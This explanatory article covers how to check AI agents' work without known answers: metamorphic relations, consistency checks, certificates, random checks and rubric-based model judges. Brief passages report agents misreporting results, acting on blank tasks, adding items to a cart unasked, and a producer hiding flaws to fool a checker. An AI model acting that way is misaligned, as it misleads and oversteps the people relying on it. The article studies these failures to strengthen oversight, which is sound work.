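Agreement on a fact can mislead as well. Say a news article reports a competitor's revenue as $80 million, while the competitor's filed accounts show $60 million. Two agents that search the web, or ten, may all find the article and report $80 million, even if they run different models. Asking for sources helps only if someone traces them to their origin, because five articles may all repeat one press release. If the company tells one agent to use only filed accounts and the other to use only news reports, the answers will be $60 million and $80 million, and a person will know to check the figure.

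## Can comparing related runs expose errors when no answer is known?

Even when nobody knows the right answer to either of two questions, it can be clear how the answers must be related. Suppose an agent searches airline listings and reports that the cheapest flight to Lisbon costs $210. The traveler then asks for nonstop flights only, and the agent finds one for $180 in the same listings. The first search also covered nonstop flights, so adding the condition can't lower the cheapest price, and at least one of the two runs is wrong.

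Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced this kind of check in a 1998 technical report and called it metamorphic testing. It relies on metamorphic relations, which must hold between the results of two or more related runs, whatever the right answers are. Unlike a pseudo-oracle, it needs only one system.

### How a metamorphic test works

The exponential function makes a simple example, because *e*ᵃ × *e*⁻ᵃ = 1 for every number *a*. Suppose a program *p* is meant to compute *e*ᵃ. The test has five steps:

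1. The tester chooses a source input, such as 0.3.
2. A transformation changes it, in this case by reversing the sign.
3. This gives the follow-up input, −0.3.
4. The program runs on both inputs, and the tester checks the relation *p*(0.3) × *p*(−0.3) = 1, allowing for rounding.
5. If the relation fails, the verdict is that the program has a fault. If it holds, the test has found nothing.

In the usual notation, a relation *Rᵢ* between the inputs implies a relation *Rₒ* between the correct outputs:

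*Rᵢ*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) ⇒ *Rₒ*(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*xₙ*)).

Suppose the program mistakenly computes *e*²ᵃ. It returns 1.822 for 0.3 instead of 1.350, and 0.549 for −0.3 instead of 0.741. Both outputs are wrong, but their product is still 1. Testing more inputs wouldn't help, since *e*²ᵃ × *e*⁻²ᵃ is always 1. Checking the relation *e*ᵃ⁺ᵇ = *e*ᵃ × *e*ᵇ wouldn't help either, because the faulty program also satisfies it.

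A relation of another kind does expose the fault. The slope of the exponential function equals its value, so for a small step *h*,

(*p*(*a* + *h*) − *p*(*a*)) / *h* ≈ *p*(*a*).

With *a* = 0 and *h* = 0.001, the left side should be close to 1, but the faulty program gives 2.002. A metamorphic relation is thus a partial oracle, because it can detect only faults that make the program's outputs violate it.

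Relations don't have to be numerical formulas. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query shouldn't increase the number of results. Google reported about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", which satisfies the relation. This check doesn't require knowing how many pages actually contain either term. Researchers have used relations like this to find failures in several search engines.

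Metamorphic testing also works on compilers when only one is available. A tester runs a program on some input, deletes code that never ran, and compiles the program again. Both versions must behave the same on that input. By the time of the survey, this method had found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM.

### When the same request can give different results

Agents vary from run to run, so two runs may differ even if changing the request had no effect. Suppose an agent shortlists a particular job applicant 70% of the time, whatever name is on the résumé. If the company runs it once with each of two names, the two decisions will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

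Guderlei and Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing, which compares many runs on the source input with many on the follow-up input. If the agent shortlists the applicant in 41 of 50 runs under one name and in 29 of 50 under the other, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. A company that tests 20 relations at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the agent satisfies them all.

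A few runs may not provide enough evidence for a verdict of pass or fail. AgentAssay, one of the systems that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, can therefore also return "inconclusive".

### How many faults relations find in software

Segura and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on metamorphic testing from 1998 to 2015. Researchers had used it to find about 295 real faults in 36 tools, 23 of them commercial or open-source programs. Most of the experiments used fewer than ten relations.

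In 2014, Huai Liu and colleagues measured how many fewer faults testers detect when they have relations instead of correct answers. Students at two universities wrote relations for five programs that implement algorithms. According to Segura and colleagues, three to six diverse relations detected about as many faults as comparing each output with the correct one, even when the students chose the relations without a systematic method.

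This result is encouraging, but it probably doesn't carry over to most of the work companies give agents. Algorithms have exact relations, such as the rule that the shortest route from *A* to *B* in a two-way network is as long as the shortest route from *B* to *A*, but a request to summarize a contract has few that precise.

### What happened with language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. They ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all now old, using tasks such as answering questions about a text and rating its sentiment. On average, the models' outputs violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests.

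*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the testing tool, reports one failure by GPT-4o. The input included the fact that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. The model had to name the features that glaciers form, or answer "unknown" if the text didn't contain the answer. It correctly answered "unknown", but after the tool added some spaces to the input, it answered "cirque".

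The researchers then checked a sample of failed relations by hand, drawing three from each combination of model, task and relation. The paper gives the sample size as both 937 and 967. About 62% of the sampled failures were real mistakes by the model, so about four in ten were false alarms. The paper once labels the 62% "FP", the usual abbreviation for false positives, but a later column by one of the researchers, *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026), confirms that it is the true positive rate. It doesn't show what share of the models' mistakes the relations found.

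False alarms varied from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task. Most arose because the transformation changed the meaning when it shouldn't have, or failed to change it when it should have. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognize. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review can legitimately raise its sentiment score. Other false alarms came from errors in the program that compared the answers, which for instance failed to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown.

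Repeating a test doesn't remove these errors. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test nine more times. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of real mistakes recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of false alarms from a bad transformation. Rerunning a test doesn't fix a bad transformation, so an alarm that persists may well be false.

The datasets came with correct answers, so the researchers could also see what the relations missed. The table gives approximate shares of all tests.

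| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation failed | 11% | 10% |

The relation held for about 73% of wrong answers. The original answer was right in about 63% of all tests and in 66% of those where the relation held, so passing this check raised the odds that the answer was right by a factor of only about 1.1. The true factor may be somewhat higher, because the program that compared answers with the dataset rejected some acceptable ones.

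In about half of the tests where the relation failed (bottom row), the original answer was right, and the mistake was often in the follow-up. For a company deciding whether to accept the original answer, a failed relation is therefore a reason to have a person look at both runs, but a poor reason to reject the original automatically.

More exact relations produce fewer false alarms. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with reasoning problems that have a version in formal logic. It transforms the formula using a law of logic, then translates the result into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The same conclusions follow from both statements.

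Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave inconsistent answers to 21–29% of 3,091 pairs. The researchers audited 360 inconsistencies and counted five as false alarms. That count may be too low, because a language model screened the 360 first and people checked only the 54 it flagged.

However, a model can make consistent mistakes even when the relation is exact. In 14% to 22% of the pairs, depending on the model, both answers were wrong and the test missed the errors. GPT-5.2 answered 73% of the original questions correctly, and when its two answers agreed, they were right 78% of the time.

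### Forecasts and decisions

A forecast has no known answer when somebody makes it, but the laws of probability relate it to other forecasts. If an agent puts the chance that a rival opens a Canadian store by June at 60%, it can't put the chance that the store opens by December at 50%. More generally,

P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1, and P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*) if *A* implies *B*.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied such relations to forecasts and bail decisions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, which a record can't do. A model making bail decisions denied one defendant bail but granted it when the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. These two decisions can't both be justified, and we can see that without knowing whether the defendant should get bail.

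*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), a later paper by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, measured the size of an inconsistency by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a law will pass and a 55% chance that it won't. It should be willing to pay $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if the law passes, and $0.55 for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. Whoever sells it both bets collects $1.15, pays out $1 whatever happens, and keeps $0.15. The paper found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known.

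Despite that correlation, a consistent forecaster can still be inaccurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies both relations above. So does one that makes a bad forecast for *A* and subtracts it from 100% to get the forecast for "not *A*".

### Tests on agents

For agents, we can compare the final states of related runs instead of their answers. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents booked travel, arranged meetings, handled support tickets and placed orders. Gupta reworded the requests, reordered their conditions, and added irrelevant details and corrections. These changes should not have affected the outcome, but agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% with the more heavily altered ones.

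Gupta already had a program that recognized the right end state, so the experiment doesn't directly show what a comparison would have found without one. The percentages correspond to 5 failures in 160 runs and 19 in 160. At least 14 of the 19 failures are paired with a successful run, however one pairs the runs of each task, and comparing the two end states would have exposed those failures.

An agent that ignores its instructions will pass any test that rewords them and expects the same result. Testers therefore also need tests in which changing the instructions must change the result. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through simulated tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could ask what the task was, but GPT-5.6 Sol still took an action in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household,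 36.7% in a science simulation and 94.6% in an online shop. It was more likely to act when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as buying a product after its options had been selected.

In another test, Liu and colleagues gave agents a different task in the same situation. One small model, which they had trained to restate its task first, correctly wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A reviewer who read only the restatement would have thought the agent was following its instructions.

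*MetaAct* (2026) applies both kinds of relation to guards, small programs that block unsuitable actions by an agent. The researchers replayed 715 recorded actions. Four kinds of rewording that preserved the goal's meaning changed no blocking decisions, while changing the meaning led to 22 additional blocks. The second test is needed because a guard that ignores the goal would also pass the first.

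Zheng and colleagues describe a method, similar to the flight example, for detecting when simulated robots finish a task inefficiently. It varies the robot's position or the scene, and reports an error if the robot then finds a more efficient plan than the original one. Such a test can reveal a poor plan even when a check of the final state would pass it.

### Relations for ordinary agent tasks

The table lists relations that a company could use, with a case in which each would raise a false alarm.

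| Change | What must hold | Example | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | The best result can't improve | "Nonstop only" doesn't lower the cheapest fare | An airline cuts a fare between the runs |
| Reorder the documents | The answer stays the same | Twelve contracts in reverse order have the same earliest expiry date | An undated amendment replaces whatever precedes it |
| Add an irrelevant detail | The answer stays the same | A customer who wants a refund mentions moving house | The company refunds by check, so the address matters |
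| Swap two names | The choice follows the facts | Two applicants exchange names, and the agent prefers the same résumé | The agent looks the applicants up online |
| Reverse the question | The answer reverses | "Is A cheaper than B?" and "Is B cheaper than A?" | The prices are equal, so both answers are "no" |
| Divide the records | The parts add up to the whole | Overdue invoices by region add up to the company's total | Two regions share a customer |
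| Remove the goal | The agent asks before it acts | A purchasing agent receives a blank request | The agent only looks up its instructions |

Some of these relations can reveal known habits of language models. An agent that tends to agree with whatever a question suggests may answer "yes" to both price questions. If an agent favors the document it reads first, reversing the order may change its answer. Other relations test the work itself, such as whether a total includes every region.

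### Choosing relations

Relations differ in how hard they are to satisfy by chance. Segura and colleagues call a relation tighter if random outputs are less likely to satisfy it. The nonstop relation is loose. If the agent reports $210 for all flights and $230 for nonstop ones, the relation holds, and it would also hold at $900. A third run makes it tighter. Every flight either is nonstop or has a stop, so

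cheapest flight = min(cheapest nonstop, cheapest with a stop).

If the cheapest flight with a stop comes back at $240, the lower of the two later prices is $230, which doesn't match the first price of $210. One of the three runs must be wrong, even though neither later price is below the first.

The survey also recommends making follow-up runs as different as possible from the source run. In an experiment with 83 faulty programs, relations detected more faults when the two runs executed more dissimilar parts of the code. For an agent that totals overdue invoices, this suggests adding them up by customer in one run and by month in another, instead of rewording the request. An agent that doesn't account for undated invoices may include them in the total by customer but omit them from the total by month.

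Several studies in the survey found that relations for one component detect more faults than relations for a whole system. A company might therefore test the step in which an agent extracts dates from contracts separately from its final recommendation. Studies agree less on whether testers need to know how a system works internally. One found that this knowledge helps identify good relations, but another found that relations close to the program's design were less effective.

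The best way to choose relations is probably to test candidates on planted errors and on old tasks whose answers the company knows. The company can drop a relation that catches only errors the others also catch, even if it catches many. The two product relations for the exponential function are an example, since both miss the same fault.

Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations and rerunning them whenever the model or its instructions change. If a relation fails in 8% of tests every month and then in 20%, the increase deserves attention even if many of the failures are spurious, so this method can tolerate some false alarms.

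### When the world changes between runs

A relation between two runs is a reliable check only if nothing else relevant has changed. If an airline cuts a fare from $240 to $180 after the first search, both of the agent's answers may be correct. The company can avoid this false alarm by saving the listings and giving both runs the same copy. If it can't, it can repeat the original request after the follow-up. Results of $210, $180 and $210 suggest an error by the agent. Results of $210, $180 and $180 suggest that the price fell, though the agent may also have overlooked the cheaper flight the first time. Checking the $180 listing can often show which happened, because if it is a real nonstop flight that was on sale at that price throughout, the first answer was wrong.

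The first run can itself cause the change, for example by reserving the last cheap seat or leaving a note in the agent's memory that influences the second run. Each run should therefore start from the same saved state, with no memory of the other.

If one airline's fares are missing from the listings, using saved data won't expose the error, because even the three-run relation will hold. To catch it, the company needs a relation that involves another source. For example, a search on the airline's own site shouldn't find a lower fare for the same trip than the agent's cheapest result.

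If an action such as paying a refund can't be repeated, the company can run the related requests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its systems, or use a dry run, in which the agent lists the actions it would take without taking them. If a refund request and its reworded version lead to the same payment to the same account, the company can let one of them proceed.

Dry runs and sandboxes both test the agent's behavior before the real action. A dry run can't show how the agent would respond if the bank rejected the payment, and a sandbox shows this only if someone has set it up to simulate a rejection. After the live run, a program still has to check that the agent made the planned payment exactly once.

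## Can a task be changed so that its result is easier to check?

Besides comparing separate answers or related runs, a company can change the task so that the agent delivers something easier to check. This is possible because finding a result and checking it can take very different amounts of work. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as calculating it. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test.

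Preparation, such as writing an answer key, sometimes makes only some answers easier to check. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones will immediately confirm many answers, but somebody still has to look up a correct answer that isn't on the list.

### Is checking easier in general?

The theory of NP problems doesn't show that checking is easy for other kinds of problems, though it is part of the reason many people think a task can be changed so that its result is easier to check. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists expect that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, just as a password is harder to guess than to check.

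Checking a result can be harder than producing it. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

Defenders of the asymmetry reply that a customer who orders a program that halts can send it back and ask for a simpler one if she can't tell whether the one she receives halts, so she doesn't have to be able to judge every possible program. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches high can likewise ask for a taller pile instead of measuring one of 6.0000001 inches.

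This reply is weaker if the producer is trying to fool the customer, because the producer can put all its effort into hiding one flaw while the customer has to look everywhere. Reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

The defenders answer that other AI systems can look for flaws, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once it has been pointed out. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and even laypeople can often recognize the trick after an explanation. However, a trick that fooled everyone would never appear among the examples. And if no system points out a flaw, the customer still doesn't know whether the work has one.

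Both sides have a point. Checking an arbitrary result can be very hard, but a customer can often require the producer to make the result checkable. For example, somebody who sees only the product of two large prime numbers can't quickly tell that it has exactly two prime factors. If you also give them the two primes, a computer can confirm it with one multiplication and two fast primality tests.

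### Answers that come with a certificate

The two primes are a certificate, which is extra output that makes a result cheap to check. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, call an algorithm certifying if it returns a certificate with every answer. A simple program *W* then examines the input *x*, the answer *y* and the certificate *w*, and it must satisfy

*W*(*x*, *y*, *w*) = true ⇒ *y* is a correct answer for *x*.

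So the check is sound. McConnell and colleagues also require a simple proof that a valid certificate implies a correct answer, so that users can understand why it does.

Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. It is easy to confirm that 18 divides both numbers, but a larger number might divide both too. The certificate is the pair 4 and −5, because

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

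Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, and therefore 18. So no common divisor can be larger than 18.

A negative answer can also have a certificate. Say an agent has to divide wedding guests between two tables so that no two guests who have quarreled sit together. If it succeeds, the seating plan is the certificate. If it reports that no plan exists, it may be able to name three guests who have all quarreled with one another, two of whom would have to share a table. More generally, whenever no plan exists, some odd number of guests form a ring in which each has quarreled with the next. The host can see that a particular ring rules out every plan without knowing this theorem.

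Mehlhorn and Näher learned the value of certificates from a bug in their software library LEDA. A program added to the library in 1991 decided whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, using an algorithm that mathematicians had proved correct. Two years later, another researcher sent them a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, together with such a drawing. They needed some days to find the mistake, which was in the code. They then changed the program to give a certificate with each answer, either a description of the drawing for "yes" or a part of the network that makes such a drawing impossible for "no".

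Some certificates depend on an assumption about the input. If an agent reports that invoice 4417 is missing from a list that is supposed to be sorted, it can show that 4416 and 4418 are next to each other. This doesn't prove that 4417 is missing if the list is out of order, and checking the order means reading the whole list.

A certificate can also be wrong when the answer is right, so a failed check doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Still, more than 100 certifying algorithms were known by 2010, and researchers have extended the approach to other software. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies it to programs that verify other programs.

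### Random checks

Some results are easy to check without a certificate. For example, casting out nines is an old method for checking multiplication. To check that 47 × 86 = 4,042, you add up the digits of each number until only one digit is left. This gives 2 for 47 and 5 for 86. Their product is 10, which reduces to 1, and 4,042 also reduces to 1, so the answer passes.

But the wrong answer 4,402 also gives 1. The digit sum gives the remainder after division by 9, so the method misses every error that is a multiple of 9. Swapping two digits always produces such an error. Dividing by 7 instead would catch this swap, since 4,042 leaves a remainder of 3 and 4,402 leaves 6. If the checker picks a divisor at random from a large enough set of primes, any given wrong answer will probably fail, because the error has only a limited number of prime factors.

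In 1977 Freivalds published a random check for the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers. To check whether a matrix *C* equals *AB*, Freivalds's method chooses a vector *x* whose *n* entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then tests whether

*A*(*Bx*) = *Cx*.

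This takes only 3*n*² multiplications, because the method never multiplies one matrix by another. For *n* = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose an agent returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible vectors.

| *x* | *A*(*Bx*) | *Cx* | Verdict |
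|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

Half of the vectors expose the error, and the share is never lower than that. If *C* is wrong, then the matrix *AB* − *C* has some entry *d* that isn't zero. Call its column *j*. Multiplying its row by *x* gives

*d* × *xⱼ* + *r*,

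where *r* depends only on the other entries of *x*. Whatever *r* is, this sum can be zero for at most one of the two values of *xⱼ*. So one round misses an error with probability at most ½, and 20 independent rounds miss it with probability at most

(½)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576.

A correct product always passes. A pass after 20 rounds therefore multiplies the odds that the result is right by more than a million.

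The bound also holds for every wrong matrix, even one that an agent designed to deceive the checker, as long as the agent can't predict the vectors. An agent that knew *x* in advance could return a wrong matrix that gives the right value of *Cx*. Likewise, a reviewer who spot-checks ten invoices learns little about the others if the agent knows which ten the reviewer will open.

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed a general theory of such checks. As McConnell and colleagues explain, the checker may run the program on other inputs as well. It must, with high probability, accept if the program is right on every input and reject if the program is wrong on the input being checked. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject. These guarantees are stronger than those of an ordinary metamorphic relation, which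 a faulty program may satisfy on every input.

### A historical question with a certificate

Few questions outside mathematics have such a check, but one about the history of cryptography did. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations used in digital signatures. Part of each equation came from a 20-byte number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create curves it could break.

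According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the most popular explanation was that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had made the seeds from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas had forgotten the wording, and he died in 2023. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda then offered $12,288 to whoever found the phrases.

Nobody claimed the money for three years. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke theory. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from the computer's clock.

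Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing a separate version of the procedure. If you start the generator from 871696354, the clock's value at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and divide its output into 20-byte blocks, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of the widely used curve P-256.

The start time and the candidate's number are a certificate that anyone can check without trusting Claude or knowing how it found it. The chance that any possible block would match a given seed by accident is less than one in 10³⁶. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and no published seed needed more than 7,026 candidates, which gives about 4 × 10¹¹ possible blocks. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds.

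The certificate doesn't explain why 11 of the 21 valid seeds in Valsorda's list never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows the reason. The case against a backdoor also needs more than the certificate. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could pick any start time in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. That rules out a 2017 technique for targeting weak curves, which relied on 70 bits. The argument is convincing, but checking it means following the reasoning, whereas a computer can check the seeds.

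### Changing ordinary tasks

Office work rarely has a certificate for the whole result, but a company can often make parts of the work easier to check. The simplest way is to write the acceptance test before the work starts. Suppose an agent has to merge customer lists of 11,000 and 7,400 names. The test can require that the result contain at most 18,400 customers, that the unpaid balances add up to the same total as before, and that 30 customers known to be on both lists each appear once. Writing the test first prevents anyone from fitting it to the agent's result. It can also reveal that two managers disagree about whether a married couple is one customer or two.

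For written work, the company can require a table of claims, each with its source, page number and an exact quotation. If a document contains 60 factual claims and a reviewer needs five minutes to trace each one, the review takes five hours. With the quotation and page number provided, each claim might take one minute to check, and the review would take an hour. A program can confirm that every quotation appears in its source and that every number in the text appears in the table, so the agent can't leave a doubtful figure out of it. The reviewer still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim and whether the source is reliable.

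Another change is to split a single pass-or-fail verdict into separate requirements. In the research-reproduction experiment, 12 models had to reproduce a 2018 study in which two programs argue about which digit an image shows. The programs take turns revealing pixels, and a judge that sees only six pixels picks the winner. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct result. Judged as pass or fail, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been increasing since GPT-3.5.

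Separate requirements also show where a mistake is. Some attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign in the lying program's turns. Without that sign, the two programs cooperated instead of competing. An attempt that failed only the requirement covering the sign would score 13 out of 14, even though the experiment would be worthless. The score is therefore useful for locating errors and measuring progress, but not for deciding whether to accept the work. This evidence comes from one task with three attempts per model, and a different list of requirements might have shown a different rate of progress.

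A company can sometimes make a check unnecessary by limiting what the agent can do. McConnell and colleagues give the example of sorting a list. A program can easily check that the result is in order, but checking that no item has disappeared is harder. If the sorting program can only swap two items at a time, nothing can disappear, and only the order needs checking. Many websites similarly let users write comments in a simple formatting language instead of HTML, because it is hard to tell whether arbitrary HTML is harmless. If an agent is reorganizing a customer database, the company could give it a tool that can move records but can't edit or delete them.

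When an agent has to change things, a program can record their state before and after the work. The agent first lists the changes it intends to make, and the program then reports any difference between that list and what changed. Somebody has to set this up in advance, because a record of the earlier state usually can't be recreated later.

The company can also require the agent to keep its work reversible at first. An agent that has to free up storage space can move old files to a cheap archive for a year instead of deleting them. If someone needs one of the files for the annual tax report, they will notice it is missing while it can still be recovered. An agent can also leave an email in the drafts folder or a payment in a queue. Someone still has to notice any error before the result becomes final.

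### Turning a market report into checkable claims

Suppose a company that makes bicycle locks asks an agent to "write a market report on Denmark". No program can judge the result. The company could instead ask for the following parts.

| Part | What the agent delivers | What a program checks | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | Annual sales and average price, with quoted sources | The quotations are genuine, and 500,000 locks × $40 = $20 million | Whether the sales figure includes locks sold with new bicycles |
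| Competitors | Every brand on sale at three named retailers, with saved pages | The list matches the saved pages | Brands that sell only elsewhere |
| Growth | Sales for the past five years and the yearly growth rate | The rate follows from the sales figures | Whether the growth will continue |
| Regulation | Quoted passages from the laws that apply | The passages are in the current text | Whether the agent missed a law |
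| Recommendation | One page that refers to the claims above by number | Every figure on the page matches a numbered claim | Whether the company should enter the market |

The program can now reject a report with an invented quotation or a wrong total, and a reviewer can concentrate on the last column. The recommendation is still a judgment, and the report should label it as unchecked. Otherwise, a director who sees that 60 figures have passed may assume that the recommendation has passed too.

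### What the company may lose

The new task may no longer be the one the company wanted. Suppose an employee who knows the bicycle trade has heard from two shop owners that thieves now carry battery-powered grinders, so customers will soon want a different kind of lock. This might be the most valuable sentence in the report, but an agent that must cite a source for everything would leave it out because there is no page to quote. The company can reduce this loss by allowing a section of unsourced observations for a person to read.

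Sending back work that is hard to check has the same drawback. This does no harm when the customer wants a program that halts, because a simple program will do. But a company that accepts only research proposals whose benefits are easy to check will reject some of the best ones. In effect, it gets fewer false passes but more false fails.

Sometimes a smaller task with a result that is easier to check is good enough. It can be very hard to confirm that a delivery route is the cheapest possible, but easy to confirm that it visits all 40 addresses and costs less than $300. Similarly, engineers who check compilers confirm that the optimized code is correct, but not that it is the fastest possible. The company should make this choice openly, since a manager who asked for the cheapest route may not realize that the check doesn't show that the route is the cheapest.

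One way to test a redesigned task is to try to write a result that passes every check but nobody would want. This is easy for the market report, because an agent could take its sales figure from a ten-year-old source and recommend entering a market that has since collapsed. The company can add a check on the source's date, but if people keep finding such results, it should use the program only to reject reports and have a person decide which ones to accept.

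Preparation also takes time. If designing the claims table and its checks takes 12 hours and saves four hours of review per report, the company breaks even after three reports. For a single report, tracing the claims by hand takes less time. Certificates also add computing time. McConnell and colleagues report that certification makes testing whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines two to ten times slower. For some other problems, the gap in speed between the best certifying algorithm and the fastest ordinary one widens as the input grows. They add that a slow certifying program is still useful for producing test cases for a fast one. Similarly, a company could require full sourcing for one report in ten and have the agent also write an ordinary report on the same topic, to see how often the ordinary version gets a figure wrong.

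## Can a language model judge what a program cannot?

A program can confirm that every quotation in the market report on Denmark is genuine, but not that a quotation supports the claim beside it. A company could ask a model judge to assess that support. First, a person or a model turns the task into a rubric with criteria the judge can assess one at a time. The judge then receives evidence, such as the report, its sources and the agent's trajectory, and gives a verdict on each criterion. A program combines the verdicts.

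Even a capable judge will be wrong if the rubric includes a requirement nobody asked for, or if the judge isn't shown the one screenshot that reveals the mistake. Much of the recent progress has come from writing better rubrics and giving the judge better evidence.

### How the Universal Verifier works

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which judges agents that carry out tasks on websites. In an early version, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the agent against it, and tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. The verifier now writes the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the agent's trajectory.

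It also has instructions not to add requirements. In one task, an agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the artists on Spotify. An earlier rubric also required ticket information and links, so an agent could do everything the user wanted and still fail.

The criteria must not overlap. Another agent had to find which member across two boy bands has the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, so it lost points for the name but not for the net worth, because it reported Timberlake's. If the net worth criterion had also required the right man, the agent would have lost points twice for one mistake.

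The verifier gives two results. The process score is

*r* = Σ points earned / Σ points available,

summed over the criteria that apply. If the user wants ordinary blueberries only when organic ones are sold out, the criterion for ordinary ones drops out whenever organic ones are in stock. The outcome is a separate yes or no to the question of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If a login page blocks an agent that has found the right product, the process score can be perfect while the outcome is a failure.

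A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the verifier examines the most relevant ones for every criterion. It then scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's text and actions alone and once with the screenshots, and looks into any discrepancy. This caught an agent that reported an improvement of 6.2% when the research abstract gave 2.8%. A last pass searches for side effects that no rubric could list in advance. One agent, asked only to compare shipping options for a car part, had put the part in the shopping cart. Checking a typical trajectory of 47 screenshots takes about 65 model calls.

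### How often it is right

Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the share of cases on which two graders agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two graders who each pass 20% of attempts at random agree 68% of the time, so if they actually agree 84% of the time, κ is 0.5.

The table compares the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges, WebJudge and the one that comes with the WebVoyager benchmark. Microsoft's own annotators labeled 140 trajectories, and the web-automation company Browserbase managed outside annotators who labeled another 106.

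| Judge | Model | False passes, Microsoft set | False fails, Microsoft set | False passes, Browserbase set | False fails, Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

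For judgments of outcomes, the Universal Verifier's κ was 0.64 on the Microsoft set and 0.58 on the Browserbase set. WebJudge with its usual model reached 0.44 and 0.26, and WebVoyager reached 0.31 and 0.13. Running the older judges on a newer model greatly reduced their false passes but also made them reject more successes.

The 1% needs some caution because the expert who designed the verifier tuned it on those 140 trajectories, and the reported rates imply that only about 60 of them were failures. With one false pass in 60, the true rate could be as high as 9%.

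The Browserbase set is the better test. The agent succeeded in only about 17% of its attempts there, so although the verifier caught 92% of the failures, more than a third of the results it passed were wrong (roughly 7 of 19).

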